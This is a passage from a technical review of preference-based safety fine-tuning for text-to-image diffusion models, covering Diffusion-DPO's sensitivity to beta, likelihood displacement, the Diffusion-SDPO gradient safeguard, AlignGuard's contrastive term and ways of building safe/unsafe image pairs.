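When $\beta$ is below $2\tau$, the gradient is too small from the start and the model hardly changes. The margin is largest when $\beta$ is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks beyond that. Kruzhilov tested this on a 4-billion-parameter language model, using plain gradient descent. The KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$, while at very small values of $\beta$ it barely changed during training.

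In experiments on images, a small $\beta$ causes too much change instead of too little. *SIPO* (2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO was highly sensitive to $\beta$ on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The fine-tuned model's score on a human-preference benchmark fell far below the original model's at very small values, peaked at around 1 and declined slightly at 10. The choice of optimiser may explain the difference. Most developers train image models with Adam or a related optimiser, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. This cancels much of the slowdown from a small $\beta$, but the pull towards the reference model is still weaker. Kruzhilov also notes that such optimisers partly hide the effect on step size, except when $\beta$ is very small.

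In safety fine-tuning, $\beta$ controls a trade-off between suppression and retention. Park and his co-authors trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to suppress nudity, using five values of $\beta$ from 100 to 2,000. Models trained with lower values resisted more adversarial prompts but changed harmless images more, and below a certain value, unrelated abilities deteriorated quickly for little extra safety. They recommend 500 against attackers who can only write prompts, and 250 against attackers who can also use the model's weights.

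In the first experiment, the learning rate was lowered in proportion each time $\beta$ was raised, so the results mix the effects of both settings. A second experiment, on Stable Diffusion 3, kept the learning rate fixed, and higher values of $\beta$ still preserved more generative capability. As $\beta$ approaches zero, minimising the loss amounts to lowering one error and raising the other, and the images visibly degraded. The KL penalty alone preserved too little in preliminary experiments, so a separate retention term was added.

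Comparing training losses is a poor way to choose $\beta$. The loss depends on $\beta$ and the margin only through their product, and Kruzhilov found that runs with nearly identical loss curves differed several-fold in KL divergence from the reference model.

### The same loss from a worse model

Even with $\beta$ fixed, equal changes in both errors do not affect the loss, because it compares the change in one with the change in the other. The illustrative numbers below assume a reference error of 0.100 on both images and a scale of 1,000.

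| | Error on preferred image | Error on rejected image | Argument of the sigmoid | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Preferred error falls, rejected error rises | 0.0990 | 0.1015 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| Both errors rise | 0.1020 | 0.1045 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| Both errors fall | 0.0960 | 0.0985 | 2.5 | 0.079 |

In the second row, the preferred error has fallen by 0.0010 and the rejected error has risen by 0.0015, which is the result the developer wants. Multiplying the gap of 0.0025 by 1,000 gives an argument of 2.5 and a loss of $-\log\sigma(2.5) = 0.079$.

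If the denoising errors on the preferred and rejected images rise by the same amount, the preferred image becomes less likely than it was before training. The loss and the weight on the pair don't change, so the optimiser does not correct the damage. If both errors fall, the rejected image becomes more likely, which matters if the image is unsafe but may not if people merely liked it a little less.

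Language models have the same problem. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it likelihood displacement when preferred responses become less likely even as the DPO loss steadily falls. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses towards zero. Because probabilities sum to one, other outputs must gain what these two lose, and the DPO loss does not specify which outputs. In one experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*, each response was a single word or word fragment. When the preferred and rejected responses were similar in meaning, the outputs that gained most were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. Displacement isn't always harmful, because the probability may go to other good answers.

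### Why both errors can rise

Part of the explanation is that the rejected error can rise without limit, while the preferred error cannot fall below zero and in practice stops well above it, because no network can predict random noise perfectly. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) shows, for a related loss, that the gradient from the rejected image grows as the model moves away from that image, until it can overwhelm the gradient from the preferred image. The sigmoid in Diffusion-DPO restrains this by reducing the weight as the margin grows, but it does not favour lowering the preferred error over raising the rejected one. *PrefPI* (2026) describes the same weakness in its Diffusion-DPO baseline and adds a safeguard to stop the rejected error from rising indefinitely.

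The problem is worse when the preferred and rejected samples are similar. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) analyses training on pairs of nearly identical videos, where the gradients of the two errors point in almost the same direction. Raising the error on the rejected video therefore also raises the error on the preferred one, and if the rejected gradient is larger, the preferred video becomes less likely overall. This is a particular concern for safety fine-tuning, which deliberately uses pairs of images that differ in little except the unsafe concept.

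Wang and his co-authors offer a geometric explanation for the loss of quality. Natural images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel arrays, and most directions lead off it. The squared error weights errors in all directions equally, so preference training can push images off the surface as easily as along it. They trained a small diffusion model on points from a circle in a 32-dimensional space, then trained it to prefer the right half. DPO and two of its variants moved points to the right, but many points left the circle. Their remedy penalises errors more heavily in the directions where the reference model's prediction changes fastest, since those tend to lead off the surface. They report an average win rate above 60% against existing methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a larger model in the same family.

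A simpler fix is to add a term for the preferred output alone. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* adds a penalty that applies only when the trained model does worse than the reference model on the preferred video. For language models, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combines DPO with ordinary supervised training on the preferred responses. The likelihood of those responses then declined very little, but the experiments had no run without the extra term, so it is uncertain how much it helped. Limiting the margin, as the DPO variant IPO does by giving it a fixed target, would not be enough, because the model can reach that target even if its errors on both the preferred and rejected outputs rise.

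### Diffusion-SDPO: limiting the rejected image's gradient

In *Diffusion-SDPO* (November 2025), Fu, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of people's choices between generated images, and tracked the two errors over 2,000 training steps. The gap between them widened as intended, but both tended to increase. With prolonged training, the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts.

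Their remedy keeps the loss and changes how strongly the rejected image affects each step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the preferred and rejected errors with respect to the model's weights. The sigmoid multiplies both by the same factor, so it does not affect the direction of the step and the derivation can leave it out. With learning rate $\eta$, a step changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,(g_w - \lambda g_l)$$

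where $\lambda = 1$ corresponds to ordinary Diffusion-DPO. For a small enough step, the change in the preferred error $e^w$ is approximately

$$\Delta e^w \approx g_w^\top \Delta\theta = -\eta\left(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \lambda\, g_w^\top g_l\right)$$

The preferred error cannot rise, to first order, as long as the expression in brackets is not negative. If $g_w^\top g_l$ is zero or negative, this holds for any positive $\lambda$. Otherwise it requires

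$$\lambda \le \frac{\lVert g_w \rVert^2}{g_w^\top g_l}$$

This limit shows why similar pairs are dangerous. If the two gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9, for example, ordinary Diffusion-DPO raises the preferred error whenever the rejected gradient is more than about 11% longer than the preferred one. At a cosine similarity of 0.1, the rejected gradient would have to be more than ten times as long.

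Computing the limit from the full gradients made each training step about 72% slower. Fu and his co-authors therefore use the gradients with respect to the model's output, which are the differences between predicted and true noise. Writing these as $d_w$ and $d_l$, they set

$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert d_w \rVert^2}{d_w^\top d_l}$$

and restrict the result to between 0 and 1. If the denominator is zero or negative, they use 1. The training program multiplies the rejected image's gradient by $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$, which adds almost no time or memory. The constant $\mu$, also between 0 and 1, is a safety margin that compensates for using the cheaper gradients.

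The guarantee is therefore weaker in practice than in the derivation. It holds for small steps and full gradients, whereas the version that needs less computation relies on a suitable $\mu$. In the experiments, the two versions gave closely matching values of $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ after the researchers adjusted $\mu$. They acknowledge that the preferred error could still rise where the loss is strongly curved.

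On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding the safeguard to Diffusion-DPO raised ImageReward, an automatic score that predicts human preferences, from 0.17 to 0.62. The original model scored −0.05. Averaged over five automatic scores, the model trained with the safeguard beat the one without it on 68% of prompts, compared with 55% on SDXL. In longer runs, plain Diffusion-DPO improved at first and then levelled off or declined, while the version with the safeguard kept improving before it stabilised at a higher level.

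The most striking results come from FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 186,000 of their own preference pairs. GenEval and DPG-Bench measure how closely images match their prompts, and higher is better in every column.

| Model | ImageReward | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.99 | 0.66 | 85.75 |
| Diffusion-DPO | −0.78 | 0.23 | 58.97 |
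| Diffusion-DPO, learning rate 100 times lower | 0.99 | 0.66 | 85.78 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 1.11 | 0.71 | 86.36 |

Plain Diffusion-DPO reduced the model's GenEval score by about two thirds. The training was not meant to remove any concept, so a preference loss can destroy prompt fidelity even without a safety objective. Lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse but left the model almost unchanged. Results for FLUX are reported at only this one lower rate, however, and an intermediate rate might have done better.

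Much of the benefit seems to come from weakening the rejected image's gradient. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a constant $\lambda$ achieved about 71% of the full method's improvement on HPS V2 and 63% on PickScore, two other predictors of human preferences. On FLUX, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ was typically about 0.1, so the rejected image had about a tenth of its usual influence. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected images, scored slightly higher than the safeguarded method on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an ImageReward of 0.66. But it did worse than the original model on SDXL, so discarding the rejected images isn't a general solution.

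Fu and colleagues tested their method on general image preferences, not safety, so the results may not carry over. With the safeguard, both the preferred and rejected errors fell during training, as in the last row of the illustrative table. Making the rejected image more likely does little harm in Pick-a-Pic, where it is usually just the less appealing of two acceptable pictures. In safety fine-tuning, the rejected image shows the unsafe concept, so a developer using this method would have to check that the error on unsafe images was not also falling.

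## The contrastive term that rewards faithful images for safe prompts

AlignGuard applies Diffusion-DPO to each pair of images twice, once with an unsafe prompt and once with a safe one. The second application, the contrastive term, is meant to limit the damage that the first one does. Liu and colleagues released the method as *SafetyDPO* in December 2024 and later renamed it. They presented it in October 2025 at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, whose programme still has the old name in the paper's title.

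### One pair of images, two prompts

Each training item consists of an unsafe prompt $p^U$, a safe prompt $p^S$, and the images $x^U$ and $x^S$ that the original model generated for them. A language model writes the unsafe prompt, then rewrites it without the unsafe concept to produce the safe one. For example, one unsafe prompt in the paper describes bullies surrounding a terrified girl in a locker room, and a safe version might describe friends surrounding a laughing girl in the same room.

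The alignment term is the Diffusion-DPO loss for the unsafe prompt. Writing the preferred image first, the rejected image second and the prompt last, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^U)$$

When the prompt asks for the bullies, this loss makes the picture of the friends more likely and the picture of the bullies less likely. This loss teaches the model to disobey unsafe prompts, so Liu and his co-authors add a second term that rewards faithful images for safe prompts.

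The contrastive term keeps the images and their ranking but changes the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^S)$$

In the contrastive term, the preferred image is the one the prompt describes. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$, with equal weight on the two terms. Each term requires four noise predictions, so adding the contrastive term doubles the number per training item to eight.

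The original model will usually assign a higher likelihood to the safe image under the safe prompt and to the unsafe image under the unsafe prompt, from which it drew that image. Both terms still start at the same value, 0.693, because the DPO loss depends only on changes from the reference model.

A low loss on the alignment term doesn't guarantee that the model ranks the safe image above the unsafe one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows for DPO in general that, if the reference model gives a higher probability to the rejected output, the trained model can reach a low loss while still doing the same. For example, suppose that under the unsafe prompt the reference model's denoising error is 0.110 on the safe image and 0.100 on the unsafe one. Training lowers the first to 0.109 and raises the second to 0.102. With a scale $\kappa$ of 1,000, the loss falls from 0.693 to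 0.049, but the unsafe image still has the lower error and is still more likely than the safe one.

The contrastive term rarely has this problem, because the reference model already favours the faithful image and widening the gap leaves the ranking correct. But the term still trains the model to widen that gap, even though the ranking was correct before training began. A penalty for departing from the reference model would be zero at the first step, when the two models are identical, whereas the contrastive term has a gradient from the start and its loss keeps falling as the gap widens. It counts as a retention term because it is meant to preserve generative capability, but it doesn't hold the model's behaviour on safe prompts fixed.

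Even together, the two terms do not require the model to distinguish the safe prompt from the unsafe one. Both rank the image of friends above the image of bullies, so a model that always favoured the friends, whatever the prompt, would satisfy both. In the alignment term, every preferred image is a poor match for its prompt. The contrastive term probably helps by adding preferred images that do match, so training continues to reward images that fit their prompts.

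### Other meanings of "contrastive"

Liu and his co-authors write the term as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ and never expand the abbreviation. "Contrastive" is a reasonable reading, since the loss contrasts two images, but the alignment term and every other DPO loss do that too, and "consistency" would fit just as well.

In most of machine learning, contrastive learning means something different. It trains a network to give similar items similar internal representations and to move the representations of different items apart. Pan, Gao and colleagues, in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* (2024), use it in this sense. Their defence, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, addresses the attacker who retrains a safe model on harmful images. They try to move the model's representation of harmful content so far from that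 of clean content that relearning it becomes a difficult new task. The contrastive part of their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{c_f}\Big(\lVert f_\theta(c_f) - \bar f_f \rVert^2 - \lambda_c \max\big(0,\, \lVert f_\theta(c_f) - \bar f_c \rVert^2 - l\big)\Big)$$

Here $f_\theta(c_f)$ is the compressed image, or latent, that the model predicts for a harmful prompt $c_f$. The average latents for harmful and clean data are $\bar f_f$ and $\bar f_c$. The loss pulls harmful latents towards their own average and pushes them away from the clean one. In the experiments, $\lambda_c$ was 1 and $l$ was 0. With those settings, and treating the two averages as fixed, the squared terms cancel and leave

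$$-2\, f_\theta(c_f)^\top\left(\bar f_f - \bar f_c\right) + \text{constant}$$

This part of the loss applies a constant push away from the clean average, and nothing in the formula stops it. In practice, its small weight of 0.00005 and the short training run of 200 steps limit its effect.

Pan et al. also change what the model learns to predict for harmful prompts. One version transforms the harmful latents, while the other adds noise with mean −1 instead of 0. Neither version ranks a faithful image above an unsafe one. To preserve clean images, they mix in ordinary diffusion training on clean data.

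On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the defence against sexual content reduced IP from 0.36 to 0.24 with transformed latents and to 0.23 with shifted noise. After an attacker's fine-tuning, IP was 0.25 and 0.24 respectively, compared with 0.42 for the original model after the same fine-tuning. An automatic aesthetic score for clean images hardly changed on this model, but on Stable Diffusion 1.4 it fell from 6.73 to about 6.3. The simulated attack lasted only 20 training steps, and each figure is an average over 100 prompts, so the experiment shows little about a more persistent attacker.

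EraseAnything, the erasure method for FLUX, has a "reverse self-contrastive" loss that acts on the attention features of the word to erase. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), the loss pushes the features of a word such as "nude" away from its synonyms and towards unrelated concepts, whereas ordinary contrastive training would bring them closer to the synonyms. *FlowErase-OPD* lists the loss among the parts of the method that preserve unrelated concepts, although the description in *EraseAnything++* makes it sound more like a tool for erasure.

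### The term in numbers

AlignGuard's contrastive term has the same formula as the Diffusion-DPO loss, so it depends on the difference between two changes in error. The illustrative figures below give errors under the safe prompt on a scale of 1,000. The last column is the sigmoid weight, which determines how strongly the pair affects the next training step.

| Situation | Change in faithful image's error | Change in unsafe image's error | Loss | Weight |
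|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Faithful image suffers more | +0.0010 | +0.0005 | 0.974 | 0.62 |
| Unsafe image suffers more | +0.0010 | +0.0030 | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| Only the unsafe image suffers | 0 | +0.0020 | 0.127 | 0.12 |

In the second row, safety training has damaged the faithful image more than the unsafe one. The argument of the sigmoid is $-1000 \times (0.0010 - 0.0005) = -0.5$, and the loss is $\log(1 + e^{0.5}) = 0.974$. Both the loss and the pair's weight are higher than at the start, so the term works to reverse the damage.

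In the third row, the faithful image's error has risen by the same amount as in the second, but the unsafe image's error has risen by 0.003. The argument is 2 and the loss is 0.127, so the term provides little gradient even though the faithful image is still damaged. The loss is also 0.127 in the fourth row, where the faithful image is undamaged. The loss alone can't show whether retention has succeeded, so a developer also needs to track the error on the faithful image.

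Even when the term counteracts damage to the faithful image, lowering that image's error and raising the unsafe image's error both reduce the loss. Fu and colleagues designed a safeguard for ordinary preference training that could in principle protect the faithful image here, but AlignGuard came out about a year earlier and has no similar safeguard.

Equal weights in the loss don't give the two terms equal influence on training, because each term has its own sigmoid. If the alignment term's argument has reached 2.5 while the contrastive term is still at the second row's value, the sigmoids scale their gradients by 0.08 and 0.62, so the contrastive pair counts about eight times as much in the next step. This makes the sum partly self-correcting, as long as the damage appears in the gap between the two errors.

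Liu and his co-authors report no alternative weights for the terms and don't state the value of $\beta$, which strongly affected the balance between suppression and retention in Park and colleagues' experiments. Outside safety, *BideDPO* (2025) found that the gradients of plain DPO become entangled when a model has to satisfy both a text prompt and a conditioning image. AlignGuard's terms at least favor the same image, but equal weighting isn't necessarily the best choice.

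### Which prompts the term covers

The contrastive term acts only on the safe prompts in the training set, all of which were rewritten from unsafe prompts. This is sensible because the model is most likely to confuse prompts that share people, objects and settings. But such a set may never include requests for a bowl of fruit or three sleeping dogs. The term can help preserve the model's ability to generate those images only indirectly, through the shared weights, which is also how fine-tuning damages that ability.

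Some borderline requests may be missing as well. The language model is told to rewrite each prompt as a very positive statement, which may even contradict the original, so it is unlikely to produce prompts about a butcher's shop, a surgical operation or a war memorial. These requests are safe if the developer's list covers only violence and gore, but safety training could easily degrade the images generated for them because they involve blood, weapons or injuries. The everyday photo captions that Liu and his co-authors use to test quality probably include few such cases either.

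The contrastive term also does little to keep the image generated for an unsafe prompt close to the original scene. How close it stays depends mainly on the paired safe image in the alignment term, and the two can differ greatly. For example, *SPOT* (2026) shows AlignGuard generating images of notebooks for violent prompts.

### Results with and without the term

The main evidence for the contrastive term is one ablation, in which Liu and his co-authors trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the alignment term alone and compared the result with the full method. They measured IP on the CoProV2 test prompts, and FID and CLIPScore on 3,000 COCO captions.

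| Training | IP (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Alignment term only | 0.16 | 74.82 | 30.78 |
| Alignment and contrastive terms | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

The alignment term alone raised FID by 5.05 and lowered CLIPScore by 2.74. With the contrastive term added, FID rose by 1.19 and CLIPScore fell by 1.20. The contrastive term thus prevented about three quarters of the damage to FID but only a little over half of the damage to CLIPScore, which measures prompt fidelity, even though preserving prompt fidelity is its most obvious purpose.

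In its discussion of this result, the paper says that leaving out the term lowers FID and raises CLIPScore, which would mean that the term harms quality. The table shows the opposite, which fits the paper's conclusion that the term matters for preserving generative ability, so that statement is almost certainly a mistake.

AlignGuard's advantage in image quality over older methods depends on the contrastive term. With the alignment term alone, its FID was worse than those of SLD, ESD-u and UCE in their seven-category runs. The full method had a better FID and CLIPScore than all three, but its lead over SLD was very small, at 0.49 points of FID and 0.08 of CLIPScore. The two differed more clearly in suppression, with an IP of 0.27 for SLD and 0.07 for AlignGuard.

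The ablation gives one result for each version, without error bars, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary if someone repeated the training. This is a larger uncertainty than the choice of test prompts. If the experiment used all 8,000 CoProV2 test prompts with one image each, that choice would typically shift an IP of 0.16 by less than 0.01.

Two other experiments in the same paper suggest that the scores could vary considerably. When Liu and his co-authors trained AlignGuard on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data, IP was 0.10, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.07. They describe this as the expected decline with less data, but the 10% run was safer than the 25% and 50% runs. CLIPScore was about 27 in all three runs with less data, lower than when they removed the contrastive term and kept all the data. In the other experiment, using 50 prompts instead of 100 to merge the adapters raised CLIPScore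 from 32.32 to 33.34, about two thirds of the difference that the contrastive term made.

These experiments changed more than the random seed, so they don't measure noise directly, but they do make the exact size of the term's benefit doubtful. The claim that the term helps is more credible, because all three measures improved and the training loss gives a plausible reason for better quality.

### Why suppression improved too

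IP, the share of flagged images, fell from 0.16 to 0.07, even though better retention often weakens suppression. The drop is surprising at first because the contrastive term never uses an unsafe prompt.

One likely reason is that the contrastive term still uses the unsafe image. In the locker-room example, the safe and unsafe prompts share most of their words and much of their scene, so a weight change that makes the bullies less likely under the safe prompt will probably have a similar effect under the unsafe one. The contrastive term may therefore act partly as additional alignment training, since it trains the model against each unsafe image under two wordings instead of one. The extra variety could help with test prompts that use new wording.

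An increase in the size of the loss is a less likely explanation, because Liu and his co-authors trained with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser that largely cancels such an increase. A useful control would replace the safe prompt with a reworded version of the unsafe prompt. If IP fell just as far, the benefit for suppression would come from the varied wording. The difference in FID and CLIPScore between the two runs would then show more clearly what the safe prompt contributes.

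Another possibility is that the model suppresses unsafe content better when it can still generate a good alternative. The alignment term redirects unsafe prompts towards safe images, and the contrastive term trains the model to generate those images from prompts that describe them. Without that training, an unsafe prompt might produce a mixture of the unsafe and safe images. The classifiers might flag some of these mixtures, as they flagged a quarter of the ruined UCE model's images on the I2P prompts.

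The training settings could also have favoured the full method, since a learning rate or number of steps that works well with two terms may work less well with the alignment term alone. The ablation doesn't report a separate search for the best settings for each version.

### Results on three models

The full method greatly reduced unsafe outputs on all three models that Liu and his co-authors trained. Each cell in the table gives the scores before and after AlignGuard. UD (Unsafe Diffusion) is a set of 932 unsafe prompts written by people.

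| Model | IP on CoProV2 | IP on I2P | IP on UD | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.51 → 0.07 | 0.36 → 0.11 | 0.52 → 0.16 | 69.77 → 70.96 | 33.52 → 32.32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.51 → 0.12 | 0.35 → 0.12 | 0.55 → 0.17 | 70.45 → 71.99 | 34.99 → 34.13 |
| SDXL | 0.49 → 0.09 | 0.31 → 0.08 | 0.47 → 0.11 | 68.90 → 75.20 | 35.60 → 34.67 |

The paper's text gives the I2P result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 as 0.08, but the table has 0.11, and 0.08 is the figure for SDXL.

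The CoProV2 test prompts resemble the training prompts, so I2P and UD are better tests of how well the suppression generalises. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, suppression was somewhat weaker on those two sets, but still much stronger than before training. Liu and his co-authors also tested 8,000 prompts about 200 unsafe concepts that were not in the training set. IP fell from 0.41 to 0.06 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.45 to 0.06 on SDXL. Against four attack methods that search for innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe images, IP on Stable Diffusion 1.5 was between 0.07 and 0.12, compared with 0.43 to 0.67 for the original model.

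Retention was less consistent. CLIPScore fell by about one point on each model, but FID rose by 6.30 on SDXL, compared with 1.19 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1.54 on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The increase on SDXL was larger than the 5.05 that the alignment term alone caused on Stable Diffusion 1.5. FID values from different models aren't strictly comparable, but an increase this large makes it hard to conclude that the contrastive term preserves quality equally well on every model.

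The small drop in CLIPScore suggests that SDXL's images still roughly matched the captions. FID can also rise when a model's images change in style or become less varied. Liu and his co-authors measured variety as the average LPIPS distance across 2,100 pairs of outputs. It stayed at 0.71 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fell from 0.62 to 0.59 on SDXL. This slight loss of variety may have contributed to the increase in FID, but it seems too small to explain all of it. They ran the ablation only on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it is unclear how much the contrastive term helped on SDXL or whether a larger weight would have reduced the damage.

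The modest changes in FID and CLIPScore on the other two models may understate the harm. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) found that both measures can miss wrong counts, colours and positions.

### Later preference terms

*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* reuses the contrastive preference under the name "Semantic Consistency". The method trains one model to apply different limits for different users. Its data covers ten categories of sensitive content, and each user has lists of banned and allowed categories. The model receives information about the user along with the prompt and is trained on ranked pairs.

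| Prompt | User's setting | Preferred image | Rejected image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Any | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Category banned | Safe | Unsafe |
| Unsafe | Category allowed | Unsafe | Safe |

The first two rows are AlignGuard's contrastive and alignment terms. The third row makes the first more important because, for a user who allows violence, the model should favour the violent image when the prompt is violent and the harmless image when the prompt is harmless. A model that ignored the difference between the prompts would get one of them wrong, but it could satisfy both of AlignGuard's terms.

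*SafetyBPO* (2026) extends the preference training by combining a term that guides the model towards safe images with two negative terms, one for images and one for text, that push it away from unsafe content. On the I2P prompts, IP was 0.38 for the original model and 0.26 with the positive image term alone. Adding one negative term reduced it to 0.21 or 0.17, depending on which was added, and adding both reduced it to 0.11.

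With only the positive image term, the trained model often changed a picture's intended meaning, and some images had unnatural poses or oversimplified scenes. Adding the negative image term suppressed unsafe details more consistently but could remove harmless structure. The negative text term gave better backgrounds but left more unsafe detail. The full combination looked best in the published examples, but the ablation table reports only IP, so the evidence about quality consists of selected pictures.

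The experiment also included a text-level preference in the positive part of the training. This distorted the images, according to the paper, because such a preference supplies only a negative signal and no image for the model to reconstruct. If that is right, the faithful image in AlignGuard's contrastive term is essential because it gives the model a concrete target for the safe prompt.

*SafetyBPO* also creates additional prompts for each pair by changing details such as the number of objects, their positions or the background. The added variety could make the contrastive term less dependent on a single safe prompt per unsafe one. But the new prompts still start from the same harmful and safe pairs, so the training set would still leave out many ordinary requests.

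## How the safe and unsafe training pairs are built

The DPO loss compares two images, so the differences between them largely determine what the model forgets. Each training step uses the gradient of the preferred image's denoising error minus the gradient of the rejected image's. A brick wall that appears in both images contributes to both gradients, and the two contributions mostly cancel. If a wound appears only in the rejected image, its contribution isn't canceled, so training makes wounds less likely. If the wall also appears only in the rejected image, training makes brick walls less likely too.

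Accidental differences tend to cancel over many pairs, because walls will turn up in the safe images about as often as in the unsafe ones. But if the safe images all show daylight and the unsafe ones all show night, the model learns to avoid night scenes as well as wounds, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't help.

Suppose a model has drawn a bleeding man in a grey coat, sitting against a brick wall at night. Researchers have several ways to make a safe image to pair with it, and these methods preserve very different amounts of the original.

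### Rewriting the prompt

AlignGuard's training set, CoProV2, pairs an image generated from an unsafe prompt with one generated from a safe version of that prompt. Liu and colleagues started from 723 unsafe concepts in seven categories. For these concepts, they used a language model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, to write captions of up to 15 words that had to contain the exact concept, such as "blood", and use it in an offensive sense. The same model then rewrote each caption without the unsafe content. They generated an image from each version with the model they planned to fine-tune. The dataset has 23,690 prompt pairs, 15,690 for training and 8,000 for testing.

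For the bleeding man, the safe caption might describe a smiling man in a grey coat greeting friends on a sunny street, since the instructions ask for a very positive sentence. The safe image keeps only the details that remain in the caption, so the generator draws a new man in a new pose, and the procedure does nothing to preserve the wall or the camera angle. Park and colleagues found that replacing unsafe words in a prompt often changed unrelated parts of the image. The cheerfulness is probably a bigger problem, because the safe images are consistently more cheerful than the unsafe ones. Training on these pairs may teach the model to prefer happy scenes as well as bloodless ones.

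Rewriting works for any concept that a language model can describe, including harassment, which is hard to remove by editing part of a picture because it depends on what people are doing to each other. Both images also come from the model being trained, so neither looks like the output of a different generator.

*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a stricter rewriting procedure. It finds the risky phrase, replaces only that phrase where it can, and keeps the subject, lighting, viewpoint and style. It discards a pair if the new prompt is still unsafe, introduces another kind of harm or changes the main meaning. The method uses the pairs to steer the model's internal activations, not to train it with DPO. The same rules could still reduce the bias towards cheerful scenes in CoProV2, although they would not stop the generator from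 drawing a different man.

Methods that retrain only the text encoder also have to choose a safe prompt to pair with each unsafe one. According to Yousaf and colleagues, SafeCLIP moves the vector that represents the unsafe prompt towards that of a safe prompt written for the purpose, SafeR-CLIP towards that of a nearby safe prompt, and DES towards that of a distant one.

### Repainting the unsafe image

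Park and colleagues make each safe image by editing the unsafe one. Their method, DUO (direct unlearning optimisation), uses SDEdit, which adds noise to an image and then removes it under a different prompt. They add noise up to 75% of the way through the schedule. On Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, this gives the original image a weight $\alpha_t$ of about 0.24 and the noise a weight $\sigma_t$ of about 0.97. This much noise hides fine detail but leaves large shapes and areas of colour visible, so the safe image keeps the unsafe image's layout.

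During denoising, a safe prompt $c^+$ attracts the image and the unsafe prompt $c^-$ repels it. In the usual implementation, the sampler combines the two noise predictions as

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \hat{\epsilon}(x_t, t, c^-) + s\left[\hat{\epsilon}(x_t, t, c^+) - \hat{\epsilon}(x_t, t, c^-)\right]$$

with a guidance strength $s$ of 7.5. For nudity, the prompts are "dressed" and "naked". For blood, they are "a man, in comfort" and "a man, bleeding". The man in the example would probably keep his position and the dark background, but he would get a new face and perhaps a different coat.

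Park and his co-authors made 256 pairs for nudity. They used NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector, to check both images in each pair and regenerated any that failed. For violence, they made 64 pairs for each of four concepts: blood, suffering, guns and horror. Every violent prompt except "horror" begins with "a man", so the training images show little variety. Prompts such as "a man, enjoying" also bring back some of the cheerfulness that affects CoProV2.

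Even a good pair helps preserve only the safe content it shows. For example, a pair that shows a wound disappearing from a man's face gives the model no example of tomato sauce that should stay red. Park and his co-authors acknowledge that the model may get worse at generating safe concepts that look very similar to the unsafe one. They suggest adding pairs that include these concepts, but leave this to future work.

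Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation*, build pairs by rewriting the prompt and repainting the image. They criticise pairs made by editing a prompt from "nude woman" to "woman", because the images differ so much that training confuses safety with poor quality and ignoring the prompt. Their dataset, LibraAlign-100K, includes a smaller set called LibraAlign-HF, for which SDXL first draws an image from a harmful prompt. GPT-4 then writes a safe prompt with a similar meaning, and SDXL repaints the harmful image to match it. They call this inpainting, which usually means redrawing one masked area, but they describe repainting the whole image, much as SDEdit does.

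A safe prompt written as a full sentence gives the sampler more details to preserve than "a man, in comfort" does. If the prompt still mentions the grey coat and the wall, the repainted image has a good chance of keeping both. The harmful prompts also vary more than DUO's because they come from two existing collections, I2P and DiffusionDB.

This process gave 8,265 pairs. Ruan and his co-authors added 2,495 pairs from Pick-a-Pic in which both images are safe but differ in quality. The added pairs make up 23% of LibraAlign-HF and cover ordinary requests, which CoProV2 lacks. They used the rest of LibraAlign-100K, about 90,000 pairs ranked by harmfulness, to train a model that scores how unsafe an image is. Their loss combines this score with a measure of quality.

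It is hard to tell how much the better pairs contribute to the results, because the loss changed at the same time and the main ablations vary only the loss. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was also trained on images from SDXL, a stronger model, so some of SDXL's quality may have carried over.

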